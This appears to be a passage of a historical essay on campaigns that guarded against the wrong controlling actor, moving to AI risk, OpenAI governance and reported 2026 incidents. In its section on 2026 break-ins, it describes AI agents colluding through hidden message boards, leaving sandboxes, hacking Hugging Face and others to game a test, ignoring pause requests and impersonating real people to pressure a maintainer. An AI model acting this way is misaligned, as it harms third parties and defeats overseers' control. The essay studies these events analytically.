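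| Databanks | The federal government | The Privacy Act, which bound federal agencies and some contractors | Companies, which sold data back to agencies | Yes: Miller, the HEW committee and the ACLU | It opened many federal files to their subjects but left companies alone |
| Genetic engineering | Careless researchers | NIH guidelines, which bound federally funded laboratories | Companies for most products; the Soviet state for its own weapons | Partly: Lederberg and Baltimore warned of weapons but did not single out the Soviet Union | It probably prevented some accidents and had no effect on Soviet weapons |
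| Internet | The US government | Court rulings and policy changes that bound officials, and immunity for hosts | Large platforms, which the government then used | Yes: Benkler, Boyle and Lessig | It protected speech and encryption, and saved platforms legal costs |

### Five mechanisms

In most of these cases, advocates feared whoever had abused power most recently. Amateurs and companies fought the Navy's bill just after it had seized the country's radio stations. Atomic scientists turned against the army after working under its security rules, and the FBI had visited both of EFF's founders. Fear of federal databanks began with a proposal, but it grew when people learned that the army had been spying on its critics. The geneticists are the clearest exception, since nobody had yet had an accident. Recent abuse is good evidence that an actor is able and willing to do it again, but it doesn't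 show what actors who have not yet had the chance would do.

In all five cases, the safeguard bound only the actors it named. That is true almost by definition, so the reasons the safeguards were so narrow are more useful to examine. The free software licence was narrow mainly because its author had not foreseen web services. People had noticed the gaps in the Privacy Act and the NIH guidelines but lacked the votes or the legal authority to close them.

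Control often passes to an actor the safeguards did not cover, as it did with radio, databanks and the internet. Genetic engineering fits this pattern only partly, because university laboratories kept using the methods alongside the new companies. The atomic bomb does not fit, since the president had authority over it both before and after the 1946 law. Even where the pattern fits, the gap in the safeguards may not have caused the result, since the platforms also succeeded in Europe, where privacy rules were broader.

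In two cases, states regained control through private firms, by buying location data from brokers and by ordering internet companies to hand over messages. Radio is a partial example, because the Navy helped set up RCA but soon lost its influence over the company. The American government never gave up control of the bomb, and the Soviet government ran its own weapons laboratories, so neither needed to regain control through a private firm.

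The last mechanism, in which a guardian becomes the controlling actor, appears most clearly in RCA and the American bomb programme. It appears slightly on the internet, where users gave platforms more say over speech by asking them to stop harassment. Nothing similar happened with databanks or genetic engineering.

A historian with five mechanisms to choose from can fit at least one to almost any technology. A stricter test would be to define each mechanism first and then look for it in technologies that nobody considered when writing the definitions.

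### Why five errors do not give an error rate

The five cases can't show how often campaigners about the risks of new technologies misjudge the controlling actor, because nobody seems to have counted how many such campaigns there were. Five errors would be a rate of 10 percent if there had been 50 campaigns, and 83 percent if there had been only 6. Someone who set out to collect errors would find the same five cases either way.

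This problem, called selection on the outcome, comes from choosing cases because they ended a certain way. It also makes causes hard to identify. Suppose that advocates feared the latest abuser in all 5 of the failures, but also in 40 of the 45 successes. Of the 45 campaigns that feared the latest abuser, 5 would have failed, or about 11 percent, compared with 10 percent of all 50 campaigns. Fearing the latest abuser would then be almost useless as a warning sign, even though all the failures shared it.

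Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example from political science. Scholars studying why some poor countries grew rich quickly often chose Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments tightly controlled workers during their countries' fastest growth, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

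Geddes scored developing countries on labor repression from 1, where unions were free and strikes legal, to 4, where unions were illegal or wholly under government control, or violence against workers was severe. She compared the scores with each country's growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56 percent of the differences in growth. In a much larger sample that included slow-growing countries, where governments had repressed workers just as often, the figure fell to 7 percent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

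The East Asian result was misleading because the region's economies had grown by an average of 5.2 percent a year, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1 percent in Africa. Choosing countries by region was therefore much the same as choosing them by growth. The five technology campaigns have a similar weakness, because they were all largely American. The United States has a strong tradition of distrusting the federal government, and its large companies can afford to lobby. Advocates there may be unusually likely to restrain the state and leave firms alone. If so, the pattern in these cases has more to do with American politics than with new technology.

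Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory about labour. A pattern in a few chosen cases may hold in general, but those cases cannot establish that it does. She thought more highly of Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, which studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions but also looked at Prussia, Japan and Britain, where similar pressures had not led to revolution.

*Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on the same problem, considers why it should also concern historians who only want to explain a single case. Anyone who blames the Privacy Act for the trade in personal data, for example, is making a claim about what would have happened under a broader law, and needs to look at countries that had one.

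Five cases are still enough to show that advocates sometimes guard against the wrong actor. Documents from a single case can also show how the error happened. For example, the Senate committee explained in its report why it removed companies from the privacy bill, and that evidence doesn't depend on how other campaigns turned out.

### Hindsight and guards that worked

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. This hindsight bias makes it hard to judge fairly whether anyone had named the eventual controlling actor. Benkler's 1995 draft talk stands out because internet companies later did much of what he described, and historians would be quoting someone else if the old telephone companies had ended up running the internet.

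An activist in 1995 would have come across many warnings and had no way to know which would come true. A fairer test would be to take everything published on the subject by a certain date and count how many writers named each possible actor. Hindsight is less of a problem in the databank case, because Miller and the ACLU were describing what companies already did.

An actor may also look harmless because safeguards restrained it. The campaign against a Navy radio monopoly can seem excessive now because the Navy never gained that monopoly. The government never built the National Data Center or put the Clipper chip in most telephones, so nobody can check what officials would have done with them. These campaigns are easy to mistake for errors because any harm they prevented left no record.

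Historians can get some evidence from what happened where a guard was weak or missing. The lack of accidents after NIH relaxed its guidelines suggests that geneticists had overestimated the danger. Federal purchases of location data suggest that privacy advocates had been right to worry about the government, so their campaign looks more like an incomplete success than a case of fearing the wrong actor. For the German bomb, historians have better evidence in the papers that the Alsos mission captured.

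### Campaigns that named the right actor

In the mid-1960s, American car makers argued that bad drivers and poor roads caused accidents, according to the University of Delaware. In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a consumer activist, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused the makers of putting style before safety to increase profits. According to the Federal Highway Administration, he told a Senate hearing in February 1966 that society should protect "even the nut behind the wheel" from dying for a moment's carelessness, and he criticised safety advocates as well as the industry.

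President Johnson signed a safety law that September. Nader (2006) recalls in *NHTSA's Past and Potential* that the industry then had to meet compulsory federal standards for the first time. The agency that sets the standards estimates that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Half-Century Study*. The agency has an incentive to overestimate the effect of its own rules, but the benefit would be large even if the true figure were much lower.

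A historian who ended the story in 1964 could have presented car safety as another campaign against the wrong actor, because so much of the blame still fell on drivers. Geddes treats the choice of where to end a history as another form of selection on the outcome. The databank story would also look different if Congress passed a strict law on data brokers next year.

The campaign to protect the ozone layer also found the right actor. In 1974 scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how the chemical industry first tried to discredit the science. But a few large companies made most of the CFCs, and DuPont alone made a quarter of the world's supply, according to GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*.

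DuPont spent about $70 million in the late 1970s on finding substitutes for CFCs. In 1986 it publicly backed international limits on CFCs, and many observers suspected that it hoped to dominate the market for replacements. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs, in September 1987.

The treaty did not cover substitutes known as HCFCs, which damaged ozone less than the chemicals they replaced. Companies rushed to make more of one HCFC despite scientists' warnings in 1988. The treaty also exempted chemicals that factories turn into other products, because governments believed that only 0.5 percent would leak. Scientists now put the leakage at about 3.6 percent, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery from 2066 to 2073, according to *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* (Winn, 2026).

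Someone also kept producing CFC-11, a banned chemical, after 2010 without reporting it. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* reports that monitoring stations detected the extra emissions while their effect on ozone was still very small. Governments meet every year to review the treaty and have tightened it several times. This made the treaty much easier to correct than the Privacy Act.

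Landmines are a less comfortable example. The campaigners behind the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty mainly pressed governments, which had armies and stockpiles of mines. The treaty bans its members from making, storing, selling or using mines that a person sets off by stepping on them. It now binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Russia never joined and has used mines widely in Ukraine. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left, citing regional security, and Ukraine has suspended the treaty, which the treaty's terms do not allow.

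Armed groups are outside the treaty too. They used mines in 10 member countries, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), and the campaign now asks them to respect the ban. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. Governments were the right actor to name, but the treaty cannot bind those that refuse to join or want to leave.

These campaigns differ most clearly from radio or the internet in their timing. People had been driving cars and laying mines for decades, so everyone knew who made and used them. The warning about CFCs came before the damage was visible, but after the industry was well established. By the late 1950s ozone loss was already large enough for modern satellites to have detected it, according to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*. As in the trade-off Collingridge described,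 the advocates did not have to guess who would control the technology, but by the time they acted people had already suffered some of the harm.

Timing can't be the whole explanation, because credit bureaus were also well established when Congress left most companies out of the Privacy Act. The type of rule probably mattered too. The American safety standards apply to any company that sells a new car in the country, including one founded after the law, so they are close to an actor-neutral guard, one that works whoever holds the technology. Business interests also mattered. DuPont could hope to profit from a ban on CFCs, while companies that kept personal files expected only costs from a privacy law.

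The campaigns over cars, ozone and landmines show that advocates can identify the right actor. But neither these three cases nor the five failures were chosen at random, so it would be a mistake to combine them and report five errors in eight campaigns. Estimating the real error rate would require a list chosen without regard to how the campaigns ended, such as every technology whose dangers Congress investigated in a given period.

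### What AI researchers take from nuclear history

People who write about AI policy often reason from a single technology. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice on AI. Some examine one episode closely, such as Szilard's attempts at secrecy, some compare nuclear technology with aviation or biotechnology, and others use nuclear history mainly to introduce a proposal. The works also draw on different parts of that history, from the discovery of fission to the regulation of power stations.

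Hatz found that these authors' arguments seldom depend on AI closely resembling nuclear weapons. Some borrow concepts such as deterrence, and some use past failures to argue against a policy. Others point to the Baruch Plan as proof that governments have seriously considered drastic measures before.

The same events can support different advice. Katja Grace thought Szilard's secrecy had limited or ambiguous results. The philosopher Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security, and concluded that AI developers should not delay safety work in the hope that secrecy would keep them well ahead of rivals. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can do harm by making organisations deliberate badly and rivals trust each other less.

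Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. Software is harder to detect than uranium, AI is developing quickly and unpredictably, and governments lack the agreement about its dangers that they had about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Other objections concern the method itself. Ord points out that nobody can rerun history to see what another policy would have done, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn about drawing conclusions from one case with a possibly biased record.

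Hatz replies that differences can be useful, since we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defence of careful comparison, but the review cannot show that such comparisons usually lead to good advice. Hatz included only works that drew insights from the nuclear case and made recommendations, which would have excluded a writer who studied the history and found nothing to recommend. Hatz also did not check whether any of the recommendations had worked.

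The most serious objection to applying the nuclear case to the question of who will control AI is that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology almost from the start. The scientists who feared the army in 1945 were choosing between parts of one government, so we can learn little from their experience about restraining a company. The history of databanks or the internet is probably a better guide to that.

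## 2000 to 2026: AI systems as the source of danger

The founders of the field of AI safety thought the main danger would come from AI systems themselves, rather than from governments or the companies that now lead the field. A system might end up with aims that its developers and users did not intend, which researchers call misalignment, and a capable enough system might pursue those aims whatever anyone did to stop it. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations that nobody had told them to attack, which made this fear harder to dismiss.

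### From Yudkowsky to *Superintelligence*

Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a survey of ways AI could harm whole societies, traces the worry about AI systems as a source of danger back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might find it hard to give a machine the purpose they really wanted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, has spent his career on the problem. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, which later published Katja Grace's study of Szilard. At first he wanted to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, as quickly as possible, but he soon decided that one would be dangerous unless its designers first worked out how to give it good aims. In a 2008 book chapter he argued that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might have another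 use for their atoms. He also argued that well-meaning programmers could choose a bad goal, or choose a good one and accidentally build a system that pursued something else.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought these ideas to a much larger audience in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. He also argued that nearly every goal would give it a reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off.

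Bostrom also divided the problem of control in two. Whoever pays for an AI project has to make sure that the developers follow instructions, and the developers have to make sure that the system does. He spent most of the book on the second problem because he thought institutions had long experience with the first, while nobody had ever had to control a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the most extreme version of the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

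1. Developers do not write a modern AI's aims. They adjust an enormous quantity of numbers until its answers score well, and they cannot read its aims from the result.
2. A system that behaves well in training may therefore have aims that lead it to behave very differently once it has more options.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong aims would take resources that people need to live, and it would outwit anyone who tried to stop it.
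4. Developers could not learn from this mistake, because nobody would be left to try again.

If this is right, a careful company and a reckless dictator would get the same result from building a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to stop trying to build one. That would guard against all actors equally, but it would need a way to deal with governments that refuse to join, as Russia did with the landmine treaty.

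The conclusion depends heavily on the second step. If developers can align a superintelligence, it matters a great deal who owns it, because an obedient system would help its owner with almost anything, including a coup. People who fear AI systems and people who fear their owners therefore disagree partly about the technical question of how hard alignment will be.

### Why the five cases do not settle the argument

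None of the technologies in the five historical cases could act for itself. A radio station or a databank did nothing until somebody used it. The microbe that geneticists feared in 1974 comes closest to an exception, because it could have multiplied and spread without anyone's help, but it could not have looked for a way around the air locks.

This means the cases give little support to either side. A critic might argue that fear of AI systems, like the earlier fear of the Navy, distracts advocates from the companies about to take over. But in none of the five cases did advocates wrongly fear a technology's own aims. Someone worried about AI systems might argue that control often passes to an actor that advocates didn't guard against, and that this time the actor will be a machine. The cases don't support that conclusion either, because every such actor in them was a group of people.

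The cases are still useful for predicting how people will respond to safeguards. For example, the NIH guidelines applied only to laboratories with federal funding, just as a company's rules for containing its AI models apply only to that company. But only evidence about AI can show whether the models need containing.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They worked inside isolated machines that were supposed to have no internet access, and most were also supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training had begun leaving notes for one another by 12 May, and some reached the internet later that month. A team at the company saw signs of this in late May, but the managers who handled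 an outage in early July did not realise that the agents were communicating. Their staff rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the notes. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and the agents soon had a new message board.

Starting on 10 July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging system. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face reported the intrusion publicly on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

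The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answer but kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

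The disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a contractor had left the machines online.

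Days later the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported on its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs the model did things outside the test's scope that affected real people, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Constantin (2026) describes the worst of them in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*. The word "escaped" is a little misleading, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

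| Model and tester | What the model did | What harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | It took credentials and reached several hundred rows of company data |
| Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic | Published a malicious package in a public software library | 15 real systems ran the package within about an hour, and the model got into a security company |
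| Unreleased Claude model, Anthropic | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It had unauthorised access until it concluded that the company was real and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5, AISI | Tried to slip malware into an open-source project | It used fake accounts, based on real people, to pressure one of the project's maintainers |

More cases came out in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added one from January but found no others as serious in a search of about 481 million transcripts. Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) collects press reports that OpenAI's agents had also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Australia's prime minister, an OpenAI agent also got into the online portal of his country's public health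 scheme, Medicare. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September.

The companies described these events differently. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". In July Anthropic thought its own incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and said it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account seems fairer, because Opus 4.7 kept attacking the company after recognising that it was real.

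This behaviour fits the definition of misalignment but falls well short of what Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared. The agents were pursuing a test score, and the known harm was mostly stolen data and credentials. Some of OpenAI's agents did stop working on their own tasks to collect access that might be useful to the group, which resembles Bostrom's prediction about resources. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) repeats a podcaster's description of successive secret AI "civilizations". OpenAI describes something less orderly, in which agents got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause, and a few refused to take part, one of them because the hacking was "clearly unethical".

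### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In August 2026, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of its models' dangers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Most of the report's eight-part argument rests on three claims: the models probably could not do much harm in secret, they probably had no severe hidden misalignment, and Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the damage if they did. Anthropic was least confident about the safeguards, which it thought only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in all circumstances without anyone knowing.

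METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk had been low as of July, but its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

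The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR was reassured by the limits on the models' capabilities, but that reassurance weakens with each more capable model. In November, METR published a second review of the danger that AI would speed up AI research, this time with access to much more of Anthropic's private data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If AI does speed up AI research, the limits that reassured METR could disappear sooner than anyone has planned for.

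Better reviews may not solve this, because there is no agreed way to measure the danger. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for testing whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but a model may have learned in training to do well on such tests without becoming safer. The Alsos mission could settle the question of a German bomb by capturing the physicists' papers. By contrast, researchers can read some of what a model writes while it reasons, but they don't yet know how to determine its aims from that text with the same certainty.

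### One system and one operator

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell think research of this kind looks at too small a part of the problem. They wrote in 2023 that most papers about catastrophic risk studied the misalignment of a single advanced system. In an earlier book, Russell had used a model with one human and one machine to represent humanity and all its technology. He and Critch came to think this model was not enough, because many systems with different owners could do harm together even if each did what its owner wanted.

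They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and wiped more than $1 trillion off American shares in minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage. In one of the paper's fictional stories, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, until a group of fully automated firms trade mainly with one another. The firms provide cheap goods for years. By the time people realise the firms are using up farmland and drinking water, everyone depends on them too much to shut them down.

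Researchers who study single systems can reply that their problem comes first, because a company that cannot get one AI to follow instructions cannot get a thousand to follow rules about dealing with one another. Critch and Russell accept that misalignment of individual systems remains a problem, but solving it would not prevent the events in their story, in which the firms' software does roughly what business leaders trained it to do.

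The Hugging Face break-in supports half of their objection. OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work separately, but they shared discoveries and did far more damage as a result. One agent hesitated because the attack might be unauthorised, then continued when another posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. But one company ran all the agents, so the incident provides little evidence about systems with different owners.

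Critch and Russell's remedy includes institutions that would monitor how computer systems interact worldwide. Such an institution would need access to many companies' systems, and whoever ran it could turn from a guardian into a controlling actor, as RCA did.

### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known account of how people could lose control without any takeover came two years later. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they cannot run without them. They expect AI to remove that dependence in stages:

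1. **Companies replace workers.** AI is cheaper to copy than a person is to train, and firms that insist on human staff lose business to firms that don't. In the United States about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and most families need those wages to buy things. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want.
2. **Governments need their citizens less.** They tax AI companies' profits where they used to tax wages. Automated police and armies will not refuse an order or side with protesters. Some oil states already pay less attention to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.
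3. **AI systems make more of the culture.** They write much of what people read and watch, and keep many of them company. Harmful ideas used to die out if they ruined the communities that held them, but AI systems could go on spreading such ideas regardless.
4. **Each loss makes the others worse.** Companies spend their new wealth on lobbying for fewer limits on AI. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on the state just when it has stopped depending on them.
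5. **People can no longer change course.** They may still be rich, with little say in what happens. In the worst case they cannot afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses can pay more.

This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone, even if every company and government made sensible decisions under pressure from its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each system with its owner's wishes is not enough. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome.

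Here it would be unclear who came to control the technology. Internet platforms are the nearest historical parallel, because nobody seized the open web. Slow change also worsens Collingridge's dilemma. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this kind of risk as having no single responsible agent and no defining event, so there may never be a day when the harm becomes obvious. It suggests that much of the work would have to come late, in managing how society adopts AI and ensuring people's needs are met.

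There are reasons to doubt that the process would go so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these accounts, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. That assumption looks more plausible after the advances of 2026, but offices and governments can be slow to adopt even technology that works. The theory also has difficulty explaining retired people, who do little paid work and live partly on other people's taxes, yet whom politicians are often afraid to cross. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries where the police, the soldiers and most of the taxpayers are still human, and the theory is about what happens when they no longer are.

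### Acemoglu's objection

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in Project Syndicate's *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong* (2024) that anxiety about AI comes from treating it like a person. In his view, any technology can do good or harm, so "what ultimately matters is who controls it", what they want and which regulations they face.

All five historical cases fit this view, but the events of 2026 test it better and support it more than one might expect. People at OpenAI decided to run the tests without the safeguards that protect its public products. The company later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Its monitoring system, which it had not switched on for these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the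 agents got into Hugging Face. According to *The New York Times*, whose report Görgen cites, employees had warned months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring new models properly during testing, and were told that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, similarly calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides more important issues. The word does make it easy to forget that somebody chose to run the test.

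But the incidents also show that a company can own an AI system without fully controlling it, which Acemoglu's view leaves out. OpenAI owned the models and the computers, but The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that the agents were colluding. The argument about misalignment also does not depend on treating AI like a person. Hugging Face lost its data whether or not the agents wanted anything in the human sense. The argument requires only a system that is good at finding actions that achieve a goal, including actions its owner would have forbidden.

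Kulveit and colleagues agree that AI could concentrate power in a small group of people, but they think much of that power could pass to the AI systems themselves. Owners would depend on AI decisions that were too fast, numerous and complicated for them to check. A shareholder in a fully automated company might have no real control over it.

Acemoglu's answer therefore works as long as people can take back control. OpenAI could do that in July 2026 by stopping the tests and locking away the model responsible. A country whose food and electricity came from automated companies would find it much harder.

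## 2015 to 2026: AI companies as the source of danger

OpenAI's founders would have agreed with Acemoglu that it matters who controls AI. In 2015 they thought Google was likely to build the most powerful systems first, and they started a non-profit so that no single company would own those systems. By 2026 OpenAI was one of a handful of companies that people feared for the same reason, much as RCA had raised concerns about control of radio after the Navy helped create it.

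### Why OpenAI's founders feared Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The exchange is in *OpenAI email archives*, which collects messages made public by Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI and by OpenAI's blog posts.

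A month later Altman suggested that five people govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. They would use the technology "for the good of the world", and where it wasn't obvious what that meant, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk agreed to everything. The project was meant to protect the world from concentrated power, but neither man seems to have seen a conflict between that aim and giving five people control.

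They worried most about DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He and his colleagues worried in particular about Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind.

The emails are better evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared than of what DeepMind intended. Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at the time, called most of the claims about DeepMind in them "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs OpenAI is beyond any HBO show*. He said the company's researchers were simply scientists who had opened their laboratories to Musk.

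DeepMind's founders were uneasy about Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. One structure they suggested was a kind that non-profit groups use. Google ended the talks that spring, so Hassabis, whom Musk had imagined ruling the world, failed to win independence for his own laboratory. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory.

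### The argument over who would run OpenAI

OpenAI launched in December 2015. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Musk the following March that the theory behind it was that many AI agents with about the same abilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Openness was less central to the plan than the name suggests. Musk agreed when the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told his co-founders in January 2016 that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, and that everyone should benefit from the results but not necessarily see the science.

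The non-profit soon needed more money than donors were likely to give. OpenAI wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In July 2017 Sutskever argued that progress depended on fast enough computers, which would take a lot of capital. The founders began to discuss a for-profit company. Musk wanted more than half of the shares and control at the start, though he expected his influence to fall to about a quarter as the board grew.

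On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman a letter that they had been afraid to write. They said the proposed terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They also admitted that they had neglected the question of control because they expected their own shares to be valuable.

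Musk ended the talks nine minutes later. By January 2018 he thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google, and he wanted to attach it to his car company, Tesla, which could pay for the research. He left the board in February. That December Altman told Musk he was working on a deal to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft. OpenAI, which was founded as an alternative to Google, had been using Google's computers until then.

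### What happened to the safeguards

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and said its main duty was to humanity. In March 2019 it created a company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investors' money. *Planning for AGI and beyond* later presented OpenAI's limit on profits and its promise to help a safer rival as ways to keep its incentives sound.

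| Safeguard | How OpenAI meant it to work | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Control by the non-profit | A board with a duty to humanity would govern the company, and only a minority of its members could have money in it | The non-profit still appoints and can remove the company's directors, but in October 2025 seven of its own eight directors also sat on the company's board |
| Limit on profits | The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and the non-profit would own the rest | OpenAI abolished it in October 2025 and gave the non-profit 26 percent of the shares, with a right to more if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years |
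| Promise to step aside | OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI, and help it instead | Altman left it out of the principles he published in April 2026 |

The most important test of the non-profit's control came in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within days. The board could formally replace the chief executive at any time, but it could not keep the company running without the employees and investors who wanted him. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the later restructuring to this episode.

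OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change course, and in October 2025 Delaware's attorney general accepted a revised plan on the conditions listed in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the non-profit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own rules would allow it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

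Those conditions are stronger than a promise on a website, because OpenAI accepted them to get a state official's consent. But Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The events of 2023 suggest that it tried to do so once and failed. A power to halt releases would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either, because the agents that carried it out were still being tested.

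Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company after the restructuring, slightly more than the non-profit, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also kept access to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that match human intelligence, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. In 2016, Musk had said a proposed deal for cheap computing made him feel nauseous because Microsoft wanted OpenAI to promote its products in return.

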